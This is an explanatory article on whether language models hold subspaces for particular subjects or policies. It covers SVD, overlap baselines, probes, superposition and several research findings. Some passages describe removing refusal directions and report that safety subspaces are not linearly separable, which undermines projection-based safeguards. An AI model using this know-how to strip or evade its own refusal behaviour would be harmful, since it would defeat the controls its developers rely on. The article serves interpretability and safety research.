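# Domain-specific and policy-aligned subspaces inside language model blocks

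## Blocks, subspaces, domains and policies

A large language model is a neural network that processes text as a series of short pieces (tokens) and computes a probability for each possible next token. Almost all such models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers, or blocks. For each token the model keeps a long list of numbers, and every block takes the list as input and adds to the numbers in it. Researchers can treat the list as a point in a space of several thousand dimensions and look for directions in that space that correspond to something recognisable, such as the model refusing a request. A few such directions span a subspace. A domain-specific subspace would carry what the model uses for one subject, such as medicine, law or code, and little else. A policy-aligned subspace would carry what makes the model follow one rule, such as never giving advice on a certain matter.

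A subspace that held safety and nothing else would be useful to developers, who could then use a simple projection to remove the harmful part of any later round of training, as Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. They looked for such a subspace in five open models and did not find one, although earlier defences had relied on there being one. Whether the idea works better for other rules, or for subjects, depends a good deal on how researchers define and measure these concepts.

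### One token through a block

In the text "The patient took aspirin for her", the last token is "her". The model first looks up a vector for that token. The vector's length, called the width of the model, ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, and 4,096 is common in models with seven or eight billion parameters. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The residual stream does no processing of its own, but blocks pass information to later blocks through it.

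Each block has an attention part, made up of several heads that work in parallel, and a feed-forward part. A head computes a query from the vector at "her" and compares it with a key from every token up to and including "her". It turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, uses them to mix the tokens' value vectors, multiplies the mixture by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at "her". This can carry information about "patient" to "her". The feed-forward part then takes the new vector at that position alone, expands it (typically to four times the width), applies a nonlinear function to each entry, shrinks it back to the original width and adds the result to the stream.

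With x for the vector that enters the block, y for the vector halfway and z for the vector that leaves, the update is:

y = x + Attention(x, earlier tokens)

z = y + FeedForward(y)

After the last block, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, also write the stream at any depth as the starting vector plus everything the attention and feed-forward parts have added so far. The formula omits layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before it enters each part. For a fixed input, Barez and colleagues treat this rescaling as a reweighting of the contributions, which leaves the sum intact. Usage of "block" varies. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, another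 survey, apply it to the attention part and the feed-forward part separately.

Directions in the stream matter more than individual numbers because each part adds its output to the stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, would give a model with exactly the same behaviour. The 17th number in the stream therefore has no special status. Individual entries do have special status inside the feed-forward part, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. What one part writes stays in the stream until a later part writes its negative. Since an attention head works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, two heads can write to separate subspaces and never interfere.

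Elhage and colleagues worked this out on toy models with at most two layers and no feed-forward parts, so their account shows what the architecture permits. *Talking Heads*, a study of communication between layers, found a real case in two language models, which write features into low-rank subspaces that later layers read. One of these subspaces, in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has three dimensions. The stream has less room than its number of dimensions suggests, though. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer model, the feed-forward neurons in the layers below outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one.

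### Directions, projection and singular values

If the stream had only three numbers, its value at one token, called the activation, could be h = (5, 0, 2). A direction is a vector of length one, such as u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The inner product of h and u is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 3, which measures how far h extends along u. The projection of h onto u is 3u = (1.8, 2.4, 0). Subtracting it from h leaves (3.2, −2.4, 2), a vector at right angles to u. A later block that read only along u would now receive zero.

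Now add a second direction, v = (0, 0, 1). All the vectors that u and v can build together form a plane, which is a subspace of rank 2; the rank counts the independent directions. The projection of h onto the plane is 3u + 2v = (1.8, 2.4, 2). Projecting the plane out of h leaves (3.2, −2.4, 0). For k directions of length one at right angles to one another, placed side by side as the columns of a matrix B, the general rule is:

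projection of h = BBᵀh

h with the subspace projected out = h − BBᵀh

Any other pair of perpendicular directions in the same plane would give the same two answers. The calculation identifies the subspace but not which directions inside it, if any, are meaningful on their own.

Researchers usually get their directions from data, and the standard tool is singular value decomposition (SVD). Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, write pairs of matched prompts, one that elicits a behaviour such as refusal and one that suppresses it. They subtract the second prompt's activation from the first's and stack the differences as the rows of a matrix. Suppose three pairs gave the rows (3, 4, 2), (3, 4, −2) and (6, 8, 0). SVD finds the direction that captures as much of the rows' total squared length as possible, then the best direction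 at right angles to it, and so on. The first direction is u, with a singular value of √150, about 12.2. The second is v, with √8, about 2.8. The third has a singular value of zero because no row extends along it. The squared singular values add up to 158, the total squared length of the rows, so u accounts for about 95% of it. Keeping the top k directions gives a subspace of rank k.

Sharma and colleagues subtract the average row before applying SVD, so that SVD captures how the pairs vary and not the shift they have in common. In the toy example, this small step lowers the share of u from 95% to 68%. Two groups could therefore start from the same activations and report subspaces of different apparent strength just because only one of them subtracted the average.

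### Overlap and its random baseline

Let A and B hold perpendicular directions of length one for two subspaces of ranks k and m, in a space of d dimensions. Their overlap is

overlap = ‖AᵀB‖² / min(k, m)

where ‖AᵀB‖² is the sum of the squared inner products between every direction in A and every direction in B. Sharma and colleagues get the same number from principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The next is the smallest among vectors at right angles to that first pair, and so on until the smaller subspace has no directions left. The overlap is the average of the squared cosines: 0 if the subspaces are orthogonal, and 1 if the smaller lies wholly inside the larger.

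The plane of u and v from above and the plane of the first two coordinates both contain u, so the first cosine is 1. The remaining directions, v in one plane and (−0.8, 0.6, 0) in the other, are perpendicular, so the second cosine is 0. The overlap is therefore 0.5.

That sounds substantial until one asks what chance would give. Two planes through the origin of a three-dimensional space always share a line, so 0.5 is the lowest score they can get, and randomly chosen planes average 0.67. Ponkshe and colleagues state the general baseline:

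expected overlap of two random subspaces = max(k, m) / d

On average, a random subspace of rank m captures a fraction m/d of the squared length of any fixed direction. Summing over k directions gives km/d, and dividing by the smaller of k and m gives max(k, m)/d.

Two random subspaces of rank 8 in 4,096 dimensions therefore overlap by 8/4,096, or about 0.002, which corresponds to a typical angle of more than 87 degrees. If a study reports only that its medicine and law subspaces are almost orthogonal, it has not shown that they differ from two subspaces picked at random. An overlap of 0.05 is about 25 times this baseline, even though it is small on a scale from 0 to 1.

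The overlap expected by chance rises with rank, reaching 0.25 at rank 1,024 in 4,096 dimensions. Some methods produce high ranks. Ponkshe and colleagues, for example, keep as many directions as it takes to reach a chosen share of the squared singular values. The baseline formula also assumes that every direction is equally likely, which is not true of real models. Elhage and colleagues found that the vectors for individual tokens are concentrated in a relatively small fraction of the available dimensions. If activations occupied only 200 of the 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated subspaces of rank 8 within them would overlap by about 0.04, twenty times the formula's value. A control built from real activations on unrelated text is therefore stricter than the formula, but beating it is only one of the tests that a subspace claim must pass.

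### Probes, sparse autoencoders and weight updates

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations while the model stays fixed. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) fitted a logistic regression at each layer to distinguish morally acceptable from unacceptable acts in 600 sentences. The regression's weights gave them a direction onto which they could project the activations of any other sentence. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

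A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network, trained without labels, that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Its training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total strength of the directions in use. Zhang and colleagues put the usual size of the set at 16 to 128 times the width of the model, or about 65,000 to 524,000 directions for a model with 4,096 dimensions. The set is larger than the model's width because of superposition, the idea that networks store more features than they have dimensions by giving them nearly orthogonal directions. The reconstruction is never perfect, and the errors can accumulate when a researcher feeds the rewritten activation back into the model.

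A weight update is a model's weights after a stage of training minus its weights before it. Ponkshe and colleagues subtract a base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version, apply SVD to the difference for each weight matrix, and take the top directions as the candidate safety subspace. SVD returns both input and output directions for each matrix. Only the output directions of a matrix that writes to the residual stream, or the input directions of one that reads from it, lie in the stream and can be compared with its activations. The text of their paper, *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, names the input (right) singular vectors, but its formulas use the output (left) ones.

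Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that freezes each original weight matrix and learns only an update, which is the product of two thin matrices. With rank 8 and a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The method itself limits the update to rank 8 at most, so the update's low rank is not evidence about the domain or the rule in the training data.

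### What counts as a policy, and what as a domain

"Policy" has three senses in this literature. A written policy is a rule in words, such as a hospital's requirement that its assistant never recommend a dose. A policy behaviour is a trained pattern of response, such as refusing harmful requests or agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe (sycophancy). The third sense, output policy, comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is an agent's way of choosing its actions. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in this sense when it defines agents as systems that adapt their action policy to feedback. A language model's action is its next token, so its output policy is the set of probabilities it gives to possible next tokens after any text.

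Anything in the stream that affects the output affects the output policy, so a search for the output policy's subspace would return most of the stream. A written policy, by contrast, exists outside the model, and training may instil all of it, part of it or something similar. Researchers mostly measure behaviour instead. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts for five categories of refusal, one of which they label "against policy". Their score is the log-probability of the answer REFUSE minus that of the answer COMPLY. They compute it from the output policy and use it as a proxy for a policy behaviour, but it would be the same whether or not any organisation had written the rule down.

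"Domain" is no better defined. Some studies mean a subject in a benchmark, such as the medical questions in a general examination set. Others mean a fine-tuning dataset. Ponkshe and colleagues, for example, treat learning from 20,000 mathematical word problems as useful learning and measure success by accuracy on another set of such problems. Still others mean a topic of text. Zhang and colleagues describe the common method of running text from one domain through a model and ranking its neurons or sparse-autoencoder directions by how strongly they respond. They warn that a strong response does not guarantee a causal role.

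The datasets that stand in for domains can differ in more than subject matter. Examination questions share a multiple-choice format, word problems share step-by-step answers, and legal prose has a vocabulary that a model could detect without using any legal knowledge. The overlap score can partly check for this problem. A researcher could build one medicine subspace from examination questions and another from clinical notes, then compare the two. A score near the random baseline would suggest that at least one of them reflects its dataset more than the subject.

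## What it would mean for a block to carry a subspace

A researcher who reports a medicine subspace at block 16 could mean only that a classifier can identify medical text from the part of the activation inside the subspace. They could also be making the stronger claim that the model relies on the subspace for medicine and nothing else, and that other data or another training run would give the same result. Evidence for the weaker claim is much easier to get. The table divides this range into five claims, in rough order of strength.

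| Claim | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | The subspace contains information about the domain or policy | A probe that receives only the part of the activation in the subspace predicts the property on new text, and does so better than with a random subspace of the same rank |
| Used | The model's output depends on that information | Changing the activation inside the subspace changes the output as expected, and a matched random change does not |
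| Specific | Other domains or policies do not depend on it | The same change affects the target far more than it affects other named domains or policies |
| Separable | General capability does not depend on it | Scores on broad benchmarks stay the same after removal of the subspace |
| Stable | The result does not hinge on one dataset or one run | Other datasets, other random seeds and further training give the same subspace, or one with the same effects |

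Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) complain in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that researchers often conflate the first two claims. They define a property y as linearly readable at some place in a model if a matrix W and an offset b exist such that Wh + b predicts y with an average error below a chosen tolerance on a chosen dataset. For a subspace with basis B, the probe would receive Bᵀh instead of h. The definition does not involve the model's output.

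Information can therefore be readable from the stream without the model using it. Suppose every medical text adds 2 to both the first and the second number in the stream, and later blocks read only the first. A probe on the second number would identify medical text perfectly, but setting that number to zero would change the output only through a slight rescaling in layer normalisation. Domains are especially prone to this problem because medical vocabulary alone is detectable along many directions. Only an intervention can show that the model uses the information, and interventions such as patching, which copies activations from one input into the run on another, have their own pitfalls.

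A model can also use a subspace that isn't specific to one category. Sharma and colleagues projected out the rank-2 subspace of each of their five refusal categories in turn. In Llama-3-8B, this shifted the refuse-or-comply score for that subspace's own category by 4.06 on average, and the scores for the other categories by 3.71. Random subspaces of the same rank shifted the scores by 0.013. The model clearly depends on these subspaces, but removing one affects the other categories almost as much as its own.

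A subspace is specific only relative to a list, so it can pass a specificity test and still carry something that is not on the list. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) measured how removing a refusal direction affects scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Removing the standard direction lowered Gemma 2 9B's score from 61.1 to 52.8, although earlier work had found little damage on most other benchmarks. Removing a direction optimised to leave answers to harmless requests unchanged lowered it to 56.7, so part of the loss came from the choice of direction. One could object that truthfulness is itself a trained policy, in which case the result counts against specificity but is weak evidence about general capability.

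A result that passes all these tests can still fail to be stable. Lee and colleagues recount that adding and subtracting vectors from GloVe, an early set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one. Stability across random seeds is harder to check. There is no reason to expect two models that start training from different random weights to share coordinates, so their medicine subspaces could overlap at chance level even if they did the same job. A researcher would have to align the two models first or compare the effects of removing each subspace. But when a single model is trained further, its old coordinates usually remain a sensible basis for comparison. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that researchers must show that a geometric finding is stable across seeds and training runs before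 they attribute it to anything beyond the run they studied, and add that researchers rarely do this.

### Read, written or passed through

The phrase "at block 16" is also ambiguous. Suppose the activation extends 3 units along a direction u when it enters block 16, and 3.1 when it leaves. A probe on the block's output would find u easily, but the block wrote only 0.1 of the 3.1. Because the stream is a running sum, one can trace the rest by taking the inner product of u with what each earlier part added. Block 5 might have written 2.7. Even then, the information may not have originated in block 5, which may have computed its contribution from something block 2 wrote along another direction.

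A block reads u only if multiplying u by at least one of the matrices that take input from the stream gives a non-zero result. These are the query, key and value matrices of the attention heads and the first matrix of the feed-forward part. u influences which tokens a head attends to through the queries or keys, and what the head copies from those tokens through the values. If all these products are zero, u passes through the block without affecting what it writes, again leaving normalisation aside.

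One could test whether a particular block reads a subspace by projecting the subspace out of that block's input while leaving the stream intact for later blocks. Most interventions change the stream itself. If such an intervention just before block 16 has an effect, it shows that block 16 or something after it uses the subspace, but not whether block 16 does.

A subspace found from weights describes what a block could read or write, while one found from activations describes what the stream held on certain texts, including contributions from every earlier block. An attention head with 128 dimensions can write to at most 128 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions, whatever the input. Huang and Hahn (2026), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, suggest using this limit to identify which subspaces each head reads and writes from the weights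 alone. This is harder for the feed-forward part, because its output matrix typically has four times as many columns as the stream has dimensions. These columns will usually span the whole stream, so the weights hardly narrow down where the feed-forward part can write. Researchers also look for subspaces in weight updates, the changes that training made, but they dispute whether safety training leaves a distinct subspace there.

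Measurements inside an attention head need particular care. A head uses queries and keys only through their inner products, so doubling the first number in every query and halving it in every key would change the angles between keys without changing what the model does. Models that encode position by rotating queries and keys allow a narrower set of such changes. Yao and colleagues conclude that these angles are not properties of the function the model computes. The subspace of the stream from which the head reads stays the same under such changes, so comparisons are safer there.

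### The linear representation hypothesis

The search for subspaces rests on the idea that models represent features as directions, where a feature is any property of the input, such as being a question or mentioning a drug. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, popularised this linear representation hypothesis. If x₁ is the strength of the first feature and w₁ its direction, the activation is

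h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

Their main argument is that models consist mostly of matrix multiplications. A neuron takes the inner product of its input with a list of weights, so it can select a feature in a single step if the feature has its own direction. Reading a feature encoded in a more complicated way would generally take several layers.

Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature a network uses has a direction, from a weak version, in which some do. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version but can't refute the weak one, because it doesn't say which features have directions. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim to specify the model, the place in the model, the feature and the dataset.

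Whether a probe finds a feature can depend on how the feature is defined. Lee and colleagues describe a small transformer that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62–75% of the time. Probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move reached 99% accuracy at the fourth of seven layers. The model already had the information, but organised it by player rather than by colour. A weak probe for "medicine" could likewise mean that the model divides text differently, perhaps separating advice to patients from descriptions of research.

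The survey also reports that in GPT-J and OLMo 7B, a linear map could recover relations such as country to capital, whose members often occur together in training data, but not rarer ones such as company to chief executive. If that holds generally, much specialist knowledge in law or medicine would be a poor candidate for a linear representation. The mathematical arguments for linearity apply to the vector just before the model's final matrix, but experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. In one 28-layer model, for example, probing and steering for refusal, sycophancy and several other behaviours worked best at layer 15. Lee and colleagues regard the mismatch between theory and experiment as an open problem, so the case for linear subspaces in middle blocks is empirical.

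### More features than dimensions

A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that exact orthogonality is impossible if a model represents more features than that. The feature directions must then interfere. For example, suppose three features lie in a plane with their directions 120 degrees apart, so that the inner product of any two directions is −0.5. When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a neuron that sets negative values to zero recovers the right answer. When the first two are both active at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each active feature appears at half its strength.

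Superposition causes such interference. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Rare features are seldom active together, so the benefit of storing more of them outweighs the interference.

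Perpendicular feature directions are not strictly necessary for clean reading. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate the vector a that a feature adds to the activation from the vector b that a probe uses to read it. The reading of feature i is

reading of i = x₁(bᵢ·a₁) + x₂(bᵢ·a₂) + …

This equals xᵢ if bᵢ·aᵢ is 1 and every other product bᵢ·aⱼ is 0. Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) and "happy" adds (0.6, 0.8), which are far from perpendicular. The probes (1, −0.75) for "cat" and (0, 1.25) for "happy" still recover both features exactly. But each feature now has two directions, one for reading and one for writing, and for "cat" these are 37 degrees apart. A probe and a steering vector for the same policy could therefore point in different directions without either being wrong.

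This trick cannot remove all interference once features outnumber dimensions. For m features, the products bᵢ·aⱼ would have to form the m × m identity matrix, which has rank m, but products computed in d dimensions form a matrix of rank at most d. The interference can still be small if few features are active at once. Garg and colleagues prove that when at most k of the m features are active, the number of dimensions needed for accurate linear reading grows roughly as k² log m. For non-linear reading, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough. Going from 10 to 20 active features nearly quadruples the number of dimensions that linear reading requires, whereas the total number of features can be exponential in the number of dimensions.

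A network can superpose features and still keep groups of them in separate subspaces. Huang and Hahn argue that the arrangement depends on which features exclude one another. They trained a toy network to represent 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features came in two groups of 20, and at most one feature per group was active at a time. After training, features from the same group overlapped, but every feature in one group was perpendicular to every feature in the other. Each group thus had its own subspace, which held something like a variable that takes one value at a time.

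To find such subspaces in real models without labels, Huang and Hahn rotate the activation space, split it into groups of coordinates and minimise the distance between each activation and its nearest neighbour within each group. They do this because points should cluster along a few lines when a subspace holds only one variable. In GPT-2 Small, they swapped single pieces of information, such as the position of a name, and measured how concentrated the effect was in one subspace, on a scale where 0 means an even spread. Their method scored 0.71 on average, compared with 0.21 for random subspaces and 0.56 for clusters of sparse-autoencoder directions. In models with 2 billion parameters, they found separate subspaces for facts from the prompt and facts from memory. This is good evidence that orthogonal subspaces exist in language models, though the position of a name is very different from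 a subject area or a policy.

The same theory gives a reason to doubt that each domain has its own subspace. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of how individual neurons encode features, distinguishes interference between two features that are active together from interference when only one is active. Toy models avoid the first kind but tolerate the second, so features that never occur together are the easiest to superpose. Drug names and symptoms often occur together, which should push their directions apart and raise the rank of any medicine subspace. Drug names and contract clauses rarely occur together, so giving them overlapping directions would do little harm to a model's performance. If large models behave like the toy ones, medicine and law would be more likely to share a subspace than to have one each. A policy such as answering in formal English applies to text on every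 subject, so there would be more pressure to keep its directions separate from those of every domain.

### Features that are not single directions

Some features need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months in another. Moving the activation along the circle changed the model's answers to calendar arithmetic in predictable ways, so the model uses the circle. A circle lies in a plane, so a rank-2 subspace captures it, while a probe along a single direction could not distinguish two days that are mirror images across that direction. The finding refutes the claim that every feature is a single direction, but it is consistent with features being subspaces.

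Refusal may occupy a cone rather than a full subspace. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for sets of perpendicular directions whose positive combinations all control refusal, and found such sets with up to five directions in every model they tested. These positive combinations form a cone. A subspace of rank 5 would contain the cone, but also the opposite of every direction in it and combinations with both positive and negative weights, which need not promote refusal. Rank and overlap do not distinguish the cone from the subspace that contains it.

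### Orthogonal directions can still interact

If r and v are perpendicular, projecting v out of an activation leaves its component along r unchanged. Two behaviours with orthogonal subspaces can still affect each other, because the next block takes the altered activation as input and may produce a different output along r.

For example, a stream might have two numbers, with r along the first and v along the second, and a block might add the second number to the first whenever the second is positive. The block then turns the activation (1, 2) into (3, 2). If v is projected out beforehand, the activation becomes (1, 0) and the block leaves it unchanged. Removing v therefore lowers the first number in the output from 3 to 1, even though r and v are perpendicular. For the activation (1, −2), removing v would not change the first number. A linear block could also connect the two directions, but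 a researcher could calculate that connection once from the weights. In a non-linear block, the connection depends on the input.

Wollschläger and colleagues found this effect in practice. They looked for a refusal direction perpendicular to the standard one, which is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless requests. They then removed each direction in turn while tracking the cosine between the activations and the other direction at every layer, on 128 harmful instructions. Removing either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence, which two directions r and v meet if, at every layer examined,

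cos(x, r) = cos(x with v removed, r)

cos(x, v) = cos(x with r removed, v)

where the removal also applies at all earlier layers. By adding a penalty for violations to their search, they found several refusal directions that came close to meeting the condition. It is a demanding test of whether two directions influence each other inside the model, but it does not test whether they serve different behaviours. All the directions they found affect refusal. They also applied the penalty only at the last token of harmful instructions, so the same directions might interact on ordinary medical questions.

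The results of Sharma and colleagues also suggest a gap between the geometry of subspaces and the effects of removing them. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the subspace for deceptive requests had a large effect on refusals of sexual content, but removing the subspace for sexual content had little effect on refusals of deceptive requests. The overlap between two subspaces is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain this asymmetry.

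### Why the subspace is not unique

Even within a fixed model and block, the subspace found for refusal or medicine depends on how it is estimated, starting with the choice of contrast data, so neither concept has a single subspace. Lee and colleagues note that "gender" means pairs such as king and queen in one study and sentences about nurses in another, and these need not give the same direction. Resampling the prompts within a study is a milder test. Sharma and colleagues did this and reported mean overlaps of 0.69 for Llama-3-8B, 0.40 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.33 for Mistral-7B, which they call stable because chance would give less than 0.001. However, their subspaces for different categories overlap by 0.67, 0.27 and 0.33 in the same three models. A stable subspace should overlap with its own refit much more than with another category's subspace, and the figures for Llama and Mistral show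 no such margin.

The choice of rank can reverse a conclusion. At one layer of Gemma-2-9B, Sharma and colleagues removed category subspaces of three different ranks and compared the average effect on the category itself with the effect on the others:

| Rank | Effect on the category itself | Effect on other categories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 5.1 |

At rank 1 the intervention is weak but fairly specific. At rank 3 it does more to the other categories than to its target.

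Centring the differences between paired prompts can completely change the direction found. Suppose three pairs of prompts give the differences (3, 4, 2), (3, 4, −2) and (3, 4, 0). Their average is (3, 4, 0), so the difference-in-means method returns (0.6, 0.8, 0), the direction the differences share. Subtracting the average first, as Sharma and colleagues do, leaves (0, 0, 2), (0, 0, −2) and (0, 0, 0). SVD then returns (0, 0, 1), the direction in which the differences vary from pair to pair. The two results are perpendicular, although both methods are standard.

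The inner product is the easiest choice to overlook, because software uses the ordinary one by default. A model computes its next-token scores from inner products between its final vector and a vector for each token. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that multiplying the token vectors by any invertible matrix A, and the final vector by the inverse transpose of A, leaves every probability unchanged. For any two distinct directions, some choice of A makes them perpendicular. Layer normalisation uses ordinary length, which limits this freedom inside the blocks and is a reason to prefer the ordinary inner product there.

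One line of work chooses the inner product so that concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are perpendicular. Yao and colleagues cite a reply that random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, and that the transformation itself can make them so. They also note that any invertible change of coordinates preserves the rank of a subspace, whether one subspace contains another, and whether two subspaces share a direction. Such a change can alter principal angles and the overlap score computed from them. Two subspaces that meet only at zero can therefore be orthogonal under one inner product and not under another.

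## Reading domains from activations

A researcher can test whether a domain is readable by running texts on several subjects through a model, recording the activations and looking for structure in them. Such studies find that subjects are easy to tell apart, but the structure looks more like a shared record of the current topic than a separate subspace for each subject.

### Six sciences in eleven models

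Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, ran abstracts of scientific papers through 11 open models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to a Mistral model with 24 billion. The abstracts came from computer science, electrical engineering, mathematics, physics, biology and statistics, with between 14,560 and 20,000 per field, and each belonged to only one field. At every layer, they recorded the activation at the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole abstract.

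For each of the 15 pairs of fields, they then fitted a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for a flat boundary

w·h + b = 0

with one field on each side. They set the penalty for errors so high that the classifier should make none if a perfect boundary exists. A pair counts as linearly separable if the classifier makes no errors. Six of the models give a fair picture of the results:

| Model | Width | Best layer | Average accuracy there | Separable pairs |
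|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 5,120 | 38–40 of 40 | 100% | 15 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 32 of 32 | 100% | 15 of 15 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 40 of 42 | 99.84% | 14 of 15 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 25 of 26 | 99.70% | 13 of 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 47 of 48 | 98.70% | 8 of 15 |
| GPT-2 | 768 | 12 of 12 | 96.68% | 0 of 15 |

Accuracy generally rose with depth and peaked at or near the last layer, but in the Gemma and Mistral models it rose and fell from one layer to the next. Gemma alternates between layers that attend only to nearby tokens and layers that attend to the whole text, and Saglam and colleagues suspect that the local layers temporarily mix the topics. They have not tested this by altering those layers. Computer science and electrical engineering, which share much of their subject matter, were the pair most often hard to separate.

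Saglam and colleagues do not mention a held-out test set, so they presumably measured accuracy on the same abstracts they used to fit the classifier. They left out economics and quantitative finance because each had fewer than 4,000 abstracts. This avoids the worst form of the problem, because when there are fewer points than dimensions, a flat boundary can usually separate them however they are labeled. With 40,000 points in 5,120 dimensions, a perfect boundary would almost never arise by chance, but a smaller bias remains. A least-squares classifier fitted to coin-flip labels on 40,000 scattered points would still get about 65% of them right at the width of Mistral 24B, and about 56% at the width of GPT-2. Some of the larger models' advantage may therefore come from width alone.

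Saglam and colleagues tested whether technical terms explained why the domains were separable. They masked rare words, raised the threshold until common words were masked too, and measured accuracy at the last layer of Mistral 24B and Llama 3.1 8B. Computer science and electrical engineering stopped being separable at a threshold of 10%. Accuracy for the other pairs stayed high up to 50–60%, which they take as evidence that phrasing and sentence structure also indicate the domain.

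However, the masking leaves several cues in place. It selects words by their frequency in general English, so it can miss a word like "genome" that is common in biology and rare in physics. In one computer-science abstract, the 10% threshold removed a single word and kept "reinforcement learning". The masks also stay in the text, where their number and position indicate how technical it was. The abstracts still differ in length too, with a median of 141 tokens in mathematics and 245 in biology.

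Two fields can be perfectly separable and still share a subspace. Suppose physics abstracts produce activations of the form (a, b, 1) and biology abstracts (a, b, −1), where a and b vary widely from text to text. The third number separates the fields perfectly, but both fields vary within the same plane, so SVD on each field's centred activations would give two subspaces with an overlap of 1. Saglam and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the dimensions often account for 90% of the variance within a field. In a model of width 4,096, that could still mean some 400 directions, and two random subspaces of that rank would overlap by about 0.1. The classifier needs only one direction, w, for each pair of fields, and the direction that separates physics from biology may not separate physics from mathematics.

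*Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge* (2025) ran 5,000 queries through several models and found that the activations clustered by domain for mathematics, biomedicine, law and the humanities. The clusters changed little after the models were fine-tuned on specific tasks.

### Single dimensions and the subjects they serve

A classifier can use any direction in the stream, but *Embracing Anisotropy* (Roh, Cho and Kim, 2026) examines the stream's individual numbers, called dimensions. In trained models, a few dimensions take values far larger than the rest, sometimes by a factor of tens of thousands. Roh and colleagues propose that these dimensions specialise in particular domains. The architecture gives no reason to expect much from any single dimension, since one could rotate the whole stream without changing the model's behaviour.

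They used MMLU, a benchmark of four-option examination questions in 57 subjects. From each subject they took 100 questions, 50 for identifying important dimensions and 50 for evaluation. Their score for dimension j is

sⱼ = average over layers and prompts of |average over tokens of hⱼ|

A dimension's score for a subject is the absolute value of its mean over all the tokens in a prompt, averaged over the 50 prompts and all the layers. The 100 dimensions with the highest scores are the subject's "domain-critical dimensions". The score involves no comparison between subjects.

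To check the score, Roh and colleagues set one dimension at a time to zero at every layer and reran the evaluation questions. In Gemma-2-2B, zeroing the most damaging dimension for each subject lowered accuracy by an average of 14.6 points from a baseline of 56.5%. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell by 51.3 points, from 73.3% to 22.0%. Zeroing the hundredth most damaging dimension lowered accuracy by only 2.3 points in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen.

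On average, a subject's 100 top-scoring dimensions included 89.39% of its ten most damaging ones. A random choice of 100 from Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would include about 4%. Magnitude therefore predicts importance rather well, and it takes little compute to measure.

However, a dimension can be important for a subject without being specific to it. Random guessing would get a quarter of the biology answers right, so Qwen's score of 22% suggests that it had stopped answering multiple-choice questions properly at all. The lists for different subjects are also similar. In Gemma-2-2B, the top four dimensions for high-school mathematics and high-school biology are the same and in the same order, starting with dimension 334, and the two top-ten lists share eight dimensions.

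Dimension 535, one of the shared dimensions, is 932.1 at the marker that opens every prompt and no more than about 15 at any other token in the four example prompts that Roh and colleagues print. The marker comes before any of the text, so its activation cannot depend on the subject, and the value that makes this dimension "critical" to biology is the same in every prompt.

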